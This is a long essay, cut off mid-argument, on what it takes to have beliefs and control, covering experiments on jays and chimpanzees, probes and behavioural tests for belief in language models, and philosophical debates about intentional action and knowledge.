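The birds could not have relied on sight or smell, because nothing was left to see or smell. Each trial used a new tray with a distinctive surround of Lego bricks, so a habit of searching in one familiar spot would not have helped either.

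The second group's results rule out two other explanations. If jays forgot worms faster than peanuts, or had a natural tendency to search wherever they had most recently hidden food, this group should also have switched to the peanut side after 124 hours. Birds that had learned that worms rot might still have learned during training to search the most recent hiding place, but most of their training did not support that rule because they hid both foods in quick succession.

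The analysis covered only 17 birds, five of them in the group that learned that worms rot, so the 80 percent in the table means four birds. A later study, *Revisiting episodic-like memory in scrub jays*, replicated the findings and addressed some alternative explanations. Clayton and Dickinson called the memory "episodic-like" because nobody can tell from behaviour whether a jay consciously relives hiding a worm. A jay may also judge the age of a cache by how faint its memory of hiding the food is, without any idea of a date.

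By the representationalist standard, these jays come much closer to having beliefs than a thermostat does. They retain information about each cache for days in the absence of the food, and how they use it depends on what they have separately learned about worms. But the jays received no new evidence about a particular cache between hiding the food and searching for it, so the experiment did not test whether they would revise a belief.

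### When chimpanzees change their minds

Hanna Schleihauf, Jan Engelmann and colleagues directly tested whether chimpanzees revise their beliefs in a 2025 *Science* study. They hid food in boxes and gave clues to groups of 15 to 23 chimpanzees at a sanctuary on Ngamba Island in Uganda. 404 Media's *Chimps Are Capable of Human-Like Rational Thought, Breakthrough Study Finds* describes all five experiments.

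In the first two experiments, a chimpanzee got a clue that favoured one box and made a choice, then got a clue that favoured the other box and chose again. A strong clue might be a view of the food through a window, and a weak one the rattle of something inside the box. The chimpanzees changed their choice more often when the weak clue came first. *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* (2026), a conference abstract on this research, reports that 15 animals took part and that, in each experiment, chance would produce a difference this large less than once in 1,000 times (χ² = 14.03 and 20.52). An animal that always followed the latest clue, or always kept to its first choice, would not show this difference.

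The third experiment tested whether chimpanzees notice only the strongest clue. Researchers added a box with no clue in its favour, then took away the box with the strong clue. The chimpanzees mostly chose the box with the weak clue over the one with none, so they had registered the weak clue too.

The fourth experiment tested whether the chimps were just counting clues. After the strong and weak clues, they heard either the same rattle again or a new sound, such as a piece of food dropping into the box that had rattled. They switched to that box more often after the new sound, which suggests that they recognised the second rattle as redundant. But Live Science's *Chimps 'think about thinking' in order to weigh evidence* describes the new sound as a second piece of food going in. If so, the box may also have attracted them because it contained more food.

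In the fifth experiment, the researchers undermined the original clue without giving any new evidence for the other box. A chimpanzee might choose a box because it rattled, then see the experimenter remove a stone from it. In the comparison condition, the experimenter removed a leaf, which could not have made the noise. In a visual version, the chimpanzee saw what looked like food through blurry glass, and the experimenter then revealed either a screen with a picture of an apple glued to it or a transparent screen. The 22 chimpanzees switched boxes more often when the clue had been undermined (χ² = 16.27), and the effect was similar for sights and sounds.

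If the chimpanzees switched merely because the experimenter had shown them something new, the leaf and the transparent screen should have had the same effect. If they merely avoided boxes associated with unappetising objects, the picture of an apple should not have deterred them. The result is also evidence against the idea that they kept a simple running score for each box, because a rattle that had already added to the score would still count after the stone appeared.

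The chimpanzees showed these tendencies but often chose badly. Scientific American reports that they "almost always" chose as a rational model predicts, but Nautilus' *Chimps Can Change Their Minds. Why Can't We?* (2025) gives rational choices as two or three times as common as non-rational ones, which would make between a quarter and a third of their choices non-rational.

### Whether chimpanzees have a concept of error

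Engelmann thinks the chimpanzees must have reflected on their evidence. Cathal O'Madagain, a cognitive scientist who was not involved in the study, also considers the fifth experiment crucial, telling Live Science that it shows a kind of rationality that the first two do not. The chimpanzees had to keep track of the original clue to see that the stone mattered.

The chimpanzees could have done this by thinking only about the box. A chimpanzee might conclude from the rattle that something in the box made the noise, and that it was probably food. When the stone comes out, the chimpanzee learns what made the noise and no longer has any reason to expect food. It has revised a belief in light of the evidence, which is more than the thermostat does when the ice cube is removed. But it need not have thought "my evidence was misleading", so Davidson could still deny that it has a concept of error.

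Some other experiments come closer to testing whether animals have a concept of error. Jones and Call (2024), in *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong*, let chimpanzees choose between two cups and then offered them a smaller but certain reward in place of whatever was in their chosen cup. The chimpanzees took the smaller reward more often when they had not seen where the food went. This is good evidence that they were less confident when guessing, but weaker evidence that they have a concept of error, because an animal could compare an uncertain reward with a certain one without thinking about its own beliefs.

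*Great apes and human children rationally monitor their decisions* found that apes sought more information when new evidence conflicted with equally strong old evidence. They looked first where they had originally believed the food to be. The researchers think the apes knew what they had believed and recognised that either piece of evidence could be wrong. If they are right, an animal can grasp error without language, and Davidson's third step fails. If the apes were only resolving uncertainty about the food, the study doesn't refute his third step, but his first step still looks too demanding. An animal that stores information, weighs it and gives it up when the evidence for it is undermined has most of what we want the word "belief" to explain.

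### Having beliefs and attributing them to others

Researchers test whether a chimpanzee can believe that there is food in a bucket separately from whether it can believe that a rival believes this. *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* describes a game in which a chimpanzee subject and a competitor took turns choosing from three buckets, two of which contained food. Both animals saw the experimenter hide one piece, but only the subject saw where the other went. When the competitor had already chosen, out of the subject's sight, the subject tended to avoid the bucket they both knew held food, as if it expected the competitor to have emptied it.

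Chimpanzees may even anticipate others' mistakes. *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* reports that they look towards the place where someone falsely believes an object to be, although the chimpanzees know it is no longer there.

An animal could fail every false-belief test and still have beliefs about food, trees and cats. Only Davidson's first step links having beliefs to attributing them, because it requires any creature with beliefs to have the concept of belief. Evidence that chimpanzees attribute false beliefs would therefore be awkward for him, because it would suggest both that they have the concept he thought they needed and that they acquired it without language.

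The 2026 conference abstract reports an experiment that involves both abilities. Chimpanzees chose one of two boxes, with or without evidence, and then watched a competitor choose the other. They could see whether the competitor had evidence, even when they could not see the evidence itself. They changed their minds more often when only the competitor had strong evidence than when only they had it. This result (p = 0.043) is much less secure than the results about stones and rattles.

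### Flint's search for a physical definition

All these tests rely on behaviour, which can be misleading if a system has a reason to hide what it knows. In *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge*, the AI researcher Flint (2021) looked for a definition of knowledge that an observer could apply by inspecting the internals of any physical system. He wanted to be able to detect, for example, a robot vacuum cleaner's sophisticated model of human psychology before the robot acted on it. He considered four definitions and rejected them all.

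The simplest definition of knowledge is based on resemblance: a system gains knowledge as part of it comes to look more like the world. A paper map of a coastline fits this definition, but the same map stored in a computer as zeros and ones looks nothing like a coast.

Mutual information doesn't require resemblance, so zeros and ones can carry information about a coast. But so can almost anything else. Light that has bounced off people and buildings slightly alters the electrons in a rock, so the rock's exact physical state contains a lot of information about human affairs.

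Flint's third definition counts information as knowledge only at a digital level of description, such as the zeros and ones in a computer, where we can predict what happens next without knowing the underlying physics. This excludes the rock. It also implies that a video camera left running accumulates far more knowledge than a person in the same room, although the person can do much more with what she sees.

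The last definition therefore requires the information to affect action. Under this definition, a system gains knowledge as its actions become more finely adapted to its particular surroundings. In Flint's counterexample, a ship's crew accurately map a coastline, but the ship sinks in a storm before anyone uses the map. The crew seem to have gained knowledge and then lost it, but by this definition they never had any.

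Some readers of Flint's essay defended the earlier definitions. One accepted that the rock has knowledge when we describe it at the level of quantum physics. Another argued that an object contains knowledge only relative to some way of reading it. Flint replied that there must be an objective difference between an ordinary rock from space and an alien artefact inscribed with deep facts about the universe for any intelligent species to decode.

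A dispositionalist has a better answer to the sinking ship case. A glass wrapped in foam is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, because it would break in suitable circumstances. In the same way, the crew would have steered by their map if they had survived, so they had knowledge they never used. They had this disposition even if, as Flint objects, the storm was certain to sink them. But we have to specify which circumstances are suitable, because with unlimited time and the right instruments, someone could perhaps steer by the rock as well.

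### Which disagreements affect control

Dennett and Davidson disagree about whether a thermostat has beliefs, but they would make the same predictions about the temperature of the room. The test of whether a thermostat can bring about an outcome uses only its possible actions and the information it receives. If we measure control by how often a system succeeds compared with what would happen otherwise, this disagreement changes only how we describe the thermostat. The same is true of whether believers must be conscious, unless consciousness changes what the system does.

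Stich's worry about the content of a dog's belief usually makes no difference either. The dog's ability to corner the cat does not depend on whether he believes it is in an oak or in the oldest tree in sight. But if the range of circumstances includes toy cats, it matters a great deal whether he can tell them from real ones, and we can find that out without agreeing on what he believes.

Whether a system controls an outcome can depend on how it stores and revises information. Suppose food is always in one of two boxes, and one box rattles. Half the time the rattle comes from a stone, which the experimenter then reveals. An animal that always chooses the rattling box finds the food half the time, no more often than if it guessed. An animal that switches boxes whenever it sees a stone finds the food every time. If control requires 90 percent reliability, the second animal controls whether it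 gets the food and the first does not, whichever theory of belief is correct.

A theory of belief can also affect whether a system counts as having control, because some definitions of control require mental states. Shepherd requires the mental states behind an agent's control to belong to the whole agent, so a dog's early visual system may control how it processes an image without the dog controlling that process. Beddor and Pavese require the agent to know what it is doing. Anyone who adopts either definition has to decide whether a system has the relevant mental states before saying that it has control, and may have to deny that a thermostat has control even if it always keeps the room warm.

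## Deciding whether an AI system has beliefs

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, readily answers questions about what it thinks, unlike Malcolm's dog, who barked up the wrong tree but could not tell anyone where he thought the cat was. The model's ability to answer has not settled whether it has beliefs. In *Do LLMs have beliefs*, Wilder observes that some people find it almost obvious that these systems have beliefs, while others think the idea may be a category error.

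A language model takes in some text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. A program picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers train the model to predict existing text, then usually adjust it to produce answers that people rate highly. Neither stage directly rewards the model for revealing what it believes.

A model that outputs "The cup is blue" might be reporting information it has about the cup, imitating training text in which people often call cups blue, or playing the part of someone who thinks the cup is blue. Steele, Wen and Han (2026) give a similar example in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*. Capable models that are told Anna believes a cup is blue, but that it is really red, answer "blue" when asked about Anna's belief and "red" when asked about the actual cup. A model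 can therefore have the information that the cup is red and still output "blue" when it speaks as Anna.

We can give people a financial reason to report their beliefs honestly. Suppose we ask someone for her credence x in a claim, and promise her 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the claim is true and 1 − x² dollars if it is false. If her real credence is 0.7, she can expect 79 cents if she reports it but only 70 cents if she says she is certain. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that this does not work on a language model, which can't receive the money and may not care about it. They recommend looking for beliefs inside the model instead.

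### What a probe detects

As a model processes a sentence, it represents each token by a long list of numbers, called activations, and updates them in a series of layers. A probe is a separate, much simpler program that predicts something about the sentence from some of these activations, without receiving the sentence itself. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. If there were only two activations, 2 and 1, and the weights were 1 and −0.5, the score would be 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. A positive score might mean "true" and a negative one "false".

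Researchers set the probe's weights by training it on sentences they know to be true or false, and then test it on new ones. They also need a control, because a probe might learn to sort the training sentences even if the model doesn't distinguish truth from falsehood. One control is to shuffle the labels and train the probe again. If the probe does just as well on the shuffled labels, its success on the real ones is little evidence that the model makes this distinction.

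Probes work well for some purposes. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, describe a language model that researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. Probes used the model's activations to classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 percent.

Early probes for truth were less successful. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that were highly accurate on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly", but none of their sentences contained a negation. When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences such as "Penguins cannot fly", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 percent to between 40 and 60 percent, about as good as guessing, even when they trained the probes on some other negated sentences.

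Later work suggests a reason. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, report a finding by Lennart Bürger and colleagues that models track truth along two directions in their activations. One direction distinguishes true sentences from false ones in general. The other is sensitive to whether the sentence is affirmative or negated. Suppose the two are equally strong, and the second reverses for negated sentences. A probe trained only on affirmative sentences can't separate the two directions, so it may simply add them together:

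| Sentence | General direction | Reversing direction | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ottawa is in Canada | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Ottawa is in Peru | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Ottawa is not in Peru | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Ottawa is not in Canada | −1 | +1 | 0 |

This probe would be perfect on affirmative sentences and useless on negated ones, even though the model distinguishes truth from falsehood in all four cases. A probe's failure may therefore be due to the probe rather than the model.

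In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues tried a method that did not require labelled sentences. They looked for a feature that behaves consistently, for example by taking opposite values for a sentence and its negation. Levinstein and Herrmann found this method fragile too. Many features besides truth are consistent in this way, including whether most Westerners believe the sentence.

### Four criteria for a belief-like representation

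After these failures, Herrmann and Levinstein proposed that a representation counts as belief-like to the extent that it meets four criteria: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested language models on all four. They used linear probes, with controls, on the main stream of activations that passes from layer to layer and on individual attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones.

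Accuracy means that the representation should usually be right about things we would expect the model to know. We attribute beliefs to a model to explain its success, and a representation that is mostly wrong can't explain it. Mendozza and Søgaard found that large models meet this criterion well.

Researchers can measure accuracy only on questions with settled answers, and most settled truths are widely believed and easy to check online. A representation of popular opinion could therefore score highly. Testing common misconceptions would help to expose such a representation, since it would mark "bats are blind" as true, but would not help to distinguish a representation of truth from one of expert opinion.

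Coherence means that a model's verdicts fit together. If a model represents "the cup is to the right of the dog" as true, it should also represent "the dog is to the left of the cup" as true and "the cup is not to the right of the dog" as false. The representation should also cover combinations of sentences, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was French". Researchers can test coherence without knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a model should not be confident both that it is even and that it is odd. Mendozza and Søgaard found only moderate coherence.

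That result leaves room for doubt about what the representations represent. If a verdict changes when we reword a sentence without changing its meaning, the verdict depends partly on the wording. But people are not perfectly coherent either, and Herrmann and Levinstein do not expect models to be.

Uniformity means that the same method of reading the representation should work for cities, numbers, plants and any other subject. Without it, we can't use a probe trained on known facts to find out what the model believes about a new topic, which is usually the aim. Herrmann and Levinstein saw weak evidence against uniformity in 2024, because the direction of truth seemed to differ even between positive and negative statements about cities. Mendozza and Søgaard found that probes trained on diverse data gave consistent directions across subjects. This fits the suggestion that earlier probes were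 trained on too narrow a range of sentences.

The use requirement is that a representation should help determine what the model outputs, as a belief would. Researchers test this by changing a model's activations while it runs. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. It recommends the umbrella. Then the researchers push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false", and it recommends the newspaper. The new answer is evidence of use because someone who believed that umbrellas don't help keep people dry might sensibly give it. If the model had produced gibberish, the researchers might merely have damaged it.

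Mendozza and Søgaard report that pushing activations along the directions their probes found reliably changed the models' behaviour. Their results were most encouraging for individual attention heads. They conclude that the results support attributing beliefs to language models on some standard accounts, such as a minimal form of functionalism. Functionalists define a mental state by what it does in a system, so on their view it does not require a brain.

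### Belief or mere acceptance

Friedman and Duede argue that a representation could meet all four criteria without being a belief. They ask how we could rule out that models merely accept claims. In the sense Michael Bratman developed in 1992, to accept a claim is to treat it as good enough to act on, whether or not one believes it. For example, a barrister may accept in court that her client is innocent. Her acceptance is fairly coherent, covers many topics and guides everything she says there. But she may not believe he is innocent, so outside court she might not be willing to lend him money.

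Acceptance varies with what is at stake, whereas belief should respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts. To find out which a model has, we have to change the stakes and the evidence separately. Suppose we give a model the same description of a mushroom twice and ask whether the species is edible, first for a quiz and then for somebody's dinner. The model may sensibly be more cautious about the dinner. But if its estimate of the probability that the mushroom is edible also changes, its attitude looks more like acceptance than belief.

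Friedman and Duede also worry that researchers find the concepts they look for. In the Othello experiments, probes gave very different results when researchers classified the squares by player instead of by colour. Some philosophers think people's beliefs are fragmented, so different situations bring out different beliefs. If models' beliefs are fragmented too, a probe trained in one setting could miss what a model believes in another.

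Probes can still be useful despite these objections. If the probe's reading for the mushroom stayed the same while the model's advice changed, we would have good evidence of a belief, which we would not get from behaviour alone. Friedman and Duede themselves want to combine tools for studying a model's internals with tests of its behaviour across many contexts.

Herrmann and Levinstein turned to models' internals because they thought behaviour offered too little evidence of belief. But in one respect a model's behaviour offers more evidence than a person's, because we can ask the model about the same case in sixteen separate conversations and it won't remember its earlier answers.

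### Predicting sixteen answers from one degree of belief

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, did exactly this. They asked whether a single number, interpreted as a model's degree of belief, could predict how it would answer differently worded questions about the same case. They tested nine models on 500 cases in each of three domains:

- Does a patient have chronic kidney disease, given facts such as age, weight and blood pressure history?
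- Is a particular player secretly a werewolf in a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out one another's hidden roles from conversation?
- Which of two versions of a social science experiment produced the higher average result?

Three of the sixteen prompts required the model to state how likely the answer was, one as a number, one as a choice of five ranges, and one on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other thirteen required a decision, such as whether to screen the patient. One of these let the model choose its own criterion. Four set a probability threshold above which it should act, four presented a bet, and four specified how much worse it was to miss a real case than to raise a false alarm.

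Each of these last three groups posed the same four problems in different words. A bet that wins r points or loses 1 raises the expected score if the probability of winning is above 1/(r + 1). A bet at 2 to 1 therefore has a threshold of 33.3 percent, the same as when a missed case is treated as twice as bad as a false alarm.

Smolin and Wilder write z for the degree of belief and assume that each yes-or-no decision depends on it as follows:

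ln(P / (1 − P)) = α + β ln(z / (1 − z)).

Here P is the probability that the model outputs "yes", and α and β are numbers estimated separately for each prompt. β must be positive, so a higher degree of belief always makes a "yes" more likely. The model's stated probability varies randomly around z. Without these restrictions, a sufficiently complicated formula could encode any behaviour in a single number.

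An invented example shows how the method treats an apparent contradiction. We ask a model whether a parcel will arrive by Friday, and it gives a probability of 60 percent. In a new conversation, we offer it a bet that wins 2 points if the parcel arrives by Friday and loses 1 if it doesn't. At that probability, the bet is worth 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8 points on average, but the model declines it.

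The model may have a belief about the parcel even though it refused the bet. Smolin and Wilder's method tests this by examining how the model responds to similar bets about other parcels. Suppose it accepts half the time when its degree of belief, z, is 0.7, and β is 4. The formula then implies that it accepts about 15 percent of bets when z is 0.6 and 90 percent when z is 0.8. A degree of belief of 60 percent and a general reluctance to bet therefore predict its refusal. If its choices about bets had been unrelated to its stated probabilities, no value of z would have predicted both, and there would be little point in attributing a belief to it.

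To test the method, Smolin and Wilder estimated α and β from most of the cases. In the remaining cases, they inferred z from a model's three probability answers and predicted its thirteen decisions, then did the reverse. They scored the predictions partly by how often the predictions ranked two cases in the right order, where guessing would score 0.5. For the most capable models, the predictions scored between 0.8 and 0.95 and accounted for 60 to 90 percent of the variation in the models' answers. Scores were much lower for less capable models.

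Smolin and Wilder's predictions for the most capable models remained accurate when they left out one of the three wordings, or a whole domain, while estimating how belief relates to action. For example, they could predict how a model would respond to bets after observing only its responses to thresholds and error costs. Their predictions for weaker models became much worse. This matters because a belief should help us predict what a system will do in new situations, not just summarise what it has already done.

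A model's stated probability was also a good measure of z. In the best models, this one answer had over 90 percent of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. Using two hidden numbers instead of one did not noticeably improve the predictions.

These results partly answer Friedman and Duede. The bets and error costs changed the stakes while the evidence stayed the same, and for capable models a single degree of belief still predicted the decisions. Mere acceptance should have changed with the stakes. But points in an imaginary bet are very low stakes, and the study did not test whether z changes appropriately when a model gets new evidence.

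The scores may overstate how well some weaker models did, because Smolin and Wilder kept only the cases in which a model gave a readable answer to all sixteen prompts. For Llama 3.1 70B, an older model, this removed 37 percent of the Werewolf cases, perhaps including those that confused it most.

The study also covers only questions with two possible answers, and treats each one separately. In one of its Werewolf games, the player whose viewpoint the model takes knows that exactly two of the six other survivors are werewolves. The model's probabilities that each of those six is a werewolf should therefore add up to 2. If they averaged 60 percent, they would add up to 3.6. The model could still pass Smolin and Wilder's test if its votes and bets followed from those probabilities, but it would fail Herrmann and Levinstein's coherence criterion.

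A system can also pass this test without being a very plausible believer. A short program could calculate a patient's risk of kidney disease from a formula and use the result to answer all sixteen prompts. Its answers would be easy to predict from that one number, just as a thermostat's behaviour is from the temperature at its sensor. A language model differs in that the same system also handles werewolves and survey experiments, although three domains are still a small sample of what people have beliefs about.

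### When the belief is right and the decision is wrong

Smolin and Wilder also compared the threshold in a model's instructions with the one it used. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models they show, came closest to following its instructions. Weaker models used different thresholds for the same problem depending on the wording, and often needed more confidence to act when the prompt described the action as a bet. Smolin and Wilder do not say whether this is irrational, since risk aversion could explain it.

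Such a gap matters a good deal to a claim of control. Suppose a clinic tells a model to recommend screening for every patient whose risk of kidney disease is at least 5 percent, but the model recommends it only above 20 percent. Even if its risk estimates were perfect, the model would miss every patient whose risk is between 5 and 20 percent.

### Which entity has the beliefs

If an AI system has beliefs, they might belong to the trained network, to a single conversation with it, or to a persona it adopts. Smolin and Wilder credit these distinctions to several philosophers, including Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, David Chalmers, and Pierre Beckmann and Patrick Butlin.

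The network is a natural candidate for the holder of beliefs about general facts. It learns during training that Ottawa is in Canada, and this information is available in every conversation. But when a user tells it that her parcel is late, what she says usually affects only her conversation. Herrmann and Levinstein note that a standard model retains nothing from one conversation to the next, so the network as a whole cannot be said to believe that her parcel is late.

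Even when two conversations start with the same information, a model's answers can differ. Smolin and Wilder had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, write five separate pieces of reasoning about each of 30 cases in every domain, then asked the models for a probability five times after each piece. Answers that followed the same piece of reasoning tended to be similar, and differences between the pieces typically accounted for about half of the variation in a model's answers about a case.

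Suppose a model reasons about whether Jamie is a werewolf in two separate conversations. It gives probabilities around 50 percent after focusing on Jamie's silence in one, and around 20 percent after focusing on a helpful remark in the other. To predict how the model will vote in either conversation, we should use the probability from that conversation. Smolin and Wilder found that this generally improved their predictions of decisions, sometimes substantially. Answers from a different conversation still had some predictive value, as we would expect if both conversations draw on what the network learned in training.

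Personas make it harder to decide what a model believes. If a user asks a model to speak as someone who thinks the Earth is flat, the persona will say it is flat, but the network presumably still has the information that it is round. A commenter on *Still no lie detector for LLMs*, a short version of Levinstein and Herrmann's paper on probes, warns that a feature might work like a belief only under a certain style of prompt, because a model must be able to wear "many masks".

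Smolin and Wilder's method suggests a way to test whether a belief belongs to the network or to a persona. We could infer z from a model's answers in one persona and use it to predict decisions in another. If the predictions were accurate, it would be simpler to attribute the belief to the network. If they were accurate only within each persona, the persona would be the better candidate. Some experiments also suggest that models represent facts about their own situation, such as whether they are being tested, and we can use the same approach to ask whether those representations belong to the network or the persona.

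Goldstein and Levinstein think questions about internal representation mainly concern the language model, whereas questions about action mainly concern the chatbot that developers build from it. Anyone who says "the AI" controls an outcome should specify whether they mean the model or the chatbot. A model that gives a different recommendation in every second conversation may not reliably bring about anything, even if each conversation makes sense on its own.

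### Arguments for and against belief in language models

Herrmann and Levinstein argue that a language model could have beliefs even if it was trained only to predict the next word. They say the common objection that it couldn't confuses what a system was trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected people for reproductive success, and they came to track the truth as a means to it. Tracking the truth could also help a model predict text. For example, a web page about how aliens built the pyramids probably contains other false claims, so a model that recognises the first error can better predict the rest of the page.

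Stoljar and Zhang raised a different objection in 2024, based on the norms that thinking has to meet. *How LLMs Might Think* (2026) sets out their reasoning as follows. If language models think, they are rational. A rational thinker draws conclusions that its starting beliefs support. But a language model's starting beliefs, if it had any, would be about statistical patterns in text, such as which words tend to follow "the capital of France is". Stoljar and Zhang hold that these beliefs would not support any conclusion about France. The model would therefore be irrational, so it does not think.

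*How LLMs Might Think* challenges the claim that thinking requires rationality. When a student draws a conclusion that does not follow, the teacher decides that the student made a bad inference, not that the student made none. This shows that a thinker can make mistakes, but it may not be enough to refute the claim. The student gets many other inferences right, whereas Stoljar and Zhang think a language model would get almost all of its inferences about the world wrong. Davidson held that we can't attribute beliefs at all without finding them largely coherent.

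The weaker part of the objection is its account of what a model starts from. The Othello model received only lists of moves, yet its activations contained the state of the board. Patterns in text can also support conclusions about the world. If thousands of independent writers call Paris the capital of France, that is excellent evidence that it is, and most people who have never been to France believe it for much the same reason.

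Goldstein and Levinstein make the most careful case for attributing beliefs to language models, though they stop short of concluding that models have them. They argue that, on each of the leading theories of representation they consider, models have internal states that represent the world. These states carry information about the world, affect what the model does, take part in reasoning, and mirror the structure of what they represent. Training also selects them in a way that resembles evolution.

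On nearly every theory, a believer must also be disposed to act on its representations. Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether a chatbot's outputs are stable enough to be best explained by its having goals, and find its behaviour in games suggestive but not decisive. Smolin and Wilder found that the most capable models made consistent decisions across differently worded prompts, which provides some of the missing evidence of stability. But each decision was a single answer to a single question, so these results show little about whether a model can pursue a goal over many steps.

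*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) argues that a model that meets the conditions for a lean, functional kind of belief has a real mental property, even if it lacks the experiences that accompany belief in people. This lets us attribute beliefs without settling every question about minds, and it is a reasonable way to describe a model that passes the tests above. But we can't assume that everything we know about human beliefs also applies to the leaner kind. For instance, we normally expect a person's belief to affect their plans as well as their answers, and a model's belief might not.

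*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reviews research on how models represent what other people believe. Models match human performance on static tests, and their representations of belief can help cause their answers. But the connection between those representations and planning is brittle and often works only when something explicitly activates it. For example, a model might correctly answer that Anna thinks her keys are in the drawer when they are really in her coat, then write her a plan for leaving the house that never mentions the coat. To find out whether the model can help Anna leave on time, we have to test its plans as well as its answers.

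## Deciding whether the agent must know what it is doing

People who act on purpose can usually say what they are doing. If a woman sawing a plank said she did not know she was sawing it, we might wonder whether she was sleepwalking. Elizabeth Anscombe argued in *Intention* (1957) that acting intentionally always involves knowing what one is doing. If she was right, an agent with accurate beliefs about everything around it could still fail to act intentionally because it did not know what it was doing.

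Anscombe's thesis applies to an action under a particular description. A woman sawing a plank may also be waking her neighbour. If she doesn't know that she is waking him, then by this thesis she is not waking him intentionally, even though she is sawing intentionally with the same movements.

Anscombe called an agent's knowledge of their own intentional actions "practical knowledge" and held that it does not rest on observation. Lam (2023), in *Dialectic Delicacies in Arguing for Agential Knowledge*, finds support for this in how we use the word "notice". You might notice that you are tapping your foot to some music, but it would be strange to say that you noticed you were climbing a tree to rescue a cat. It is harder to say what justifies the climber's belief, if not observation. Some philosophers answer that rational agents are entitled to beliefs about their own intentional actions because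 they could not otherwise guide those actions by reasoning. Lam objects that this argument neither proves that the entitlement exists nor explains where it comes from. But as Kelley (2024) notes in *Separating Action and Knowledge*, some of Anscombe's followers still hold that agents know what they are intentionally doing, while dropping her claim that this knowledge does not rest on observation.

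The best-known counterexample to that claim is Donald Davidson's, published in 1978. A man presses hard as he writes, trying to make ten legible carbon copies. He neither knows nor is confident that the writing is getting through to the tenth. Davidson thought that if the man is in fact making ten copies, he is certainly making them intentionally.

Michael Thompson and Will Small reply that the copier's success is too lucky to be intentional. Thompson compares him to someone buying a lottery ticket, and Small compares him to a slow, untrained runner attempting a four-minute mile. These comparisons are hard to judge because Davidson does not specify how good the man is at making copies. Thompson is right if the man gets through ten sheets once in a million attempts, but not if he does so nine times out of ten.

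### Control as a kind of knowledge

Beddor and Pavese defend a version of Anscombe's thesis by way of control. They argue as follows:

1. Anyone who does something intentionally is in control of doing it.
2. Someone is in control of doing something if and only if she knows that she is doing it, and knows this in virtue of exercising her knowledge of how to do it.
3. Therefore, anyone who does something intentionally knows that she is doing it, and knows this in virtue of knowing how.

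Their support for the second step is that it gives the right verdict in a range of cases:

| Case | Knows what he or she is doing? | Through knowing how? | In control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clown tumbles to amuse an audience | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A clumsy person trips, and realises it halfway down | Yes | No | No |
| A speaker who means to knock over his glass is so upset by the idea that his hand shakes and hits it | Perhaps | No | No |
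| Fred types the reactor's shutdown code by luck | No | No | No |
| Artemis shoots a deer hidden behind a model of a deer | No | No | No |

The last case is meant to show that justified true belief is not enough. Artemis, the goddess of the hunt, sees what looks like a deer, aims expertly and shoots. Her target is a papier mâché statue lifelike enough to fool anyone, but a real deer happens to be standing right behind it, and the arrow goes through the statue into the deer. As she shoots, Artemis has a well-justified true belief that she is shooting a deer, but it is not knowledge because it is true only by luck. She does not shoot the deer intentionally, and Beddor and Pavese conclude that control requires knowledge.

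However, we can explain Artemis's lack of control without mentioning knowledge. If the real deer had been standing a few feet to the left, she would have aimed at the same spot and missed the deer. Her skill guides the arrow to the statue, but nothing makes the arrow's path depend on where the deer is.

Kirley (2022), in *Intentional Action, Know-how, and Lucky Success*, describes a man who seems to have control over what he does without knowing what he is doing. He lives in a country where almost all guns are toys, but he happens to have picked up a real one, and he aims at a target and hits it. He does not know that he is firing a gun, because he could easily have picked up a toy that looked the same. Yet he would have adjusted his aim if someone had moved the target, so hitting it seems to be under his control. Kirley adds that the man may have been carrying the gun for months, in which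 case his luck in choosing it is long past when he shoots. If control requires knowing what one is doing, he has no control over whether he hits the target, which is hard to believe.

The theory may also count some unintentional actions as intentional. In *Practical Knowledge First*, Pavese (2022) imagines a clown who trips over his long trousers on the way to the stage and falls down the stairs. He has tumbled so often, and become so attentive to his own movements, that he recognises at once that he is tumbling. He knows what he is doing thanks to his skill as a clown, but he is not tumbling on purpose. Pavese concludes that to act intentionally, an agent must also know that he is doing one thing in order to do another. The clown is not moving his legs in order to tumble, so he fails this condition.

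### Sisyphus and the dirty water

In 2020 Juan Piñeros Glasscock argued against the thesis in a way that does not depend on whether a lucky success counts as intentional. He adapted the argument from Timothy Williamson's case that hardly any conditions are "luminous". A condition is luminous if, whenever we are in it, we are in a position to know that we are.

Hades orders Sisyphus to mop the filthy floors of the Underworld with water from a river. The water is perfectly clean at noon but gets steadily dirtier, and by midnight it is much dirtier than the floors. At noon Sisyphus is confident that he is cleaning. He becomes less confident as the day goes on, and if he is still mopping at midnight, he is certain that he is making the floors dirtier.

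The argument assumes a strong form of Anscombe's thesis, in which anyone who does something intentionally knows that she is doing it intentionally. It also assumes that knowledge needs a margin for error. If Sisyphus's belief is true now but would be false in a situation he can barely distinguish from this one, its truth is too accidental for knowledge. So if he knows that he is in some condition now, he must still be in it a moment later. Taking a moment to be a minute, and following Beddor and Pavese's reconstruction, we get:

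1. At noon, Sisyphus is intentionally cleaning the floors (from the story).
2. So at noon, he knows that he is intentionally cleaning them (from the strong thesis).
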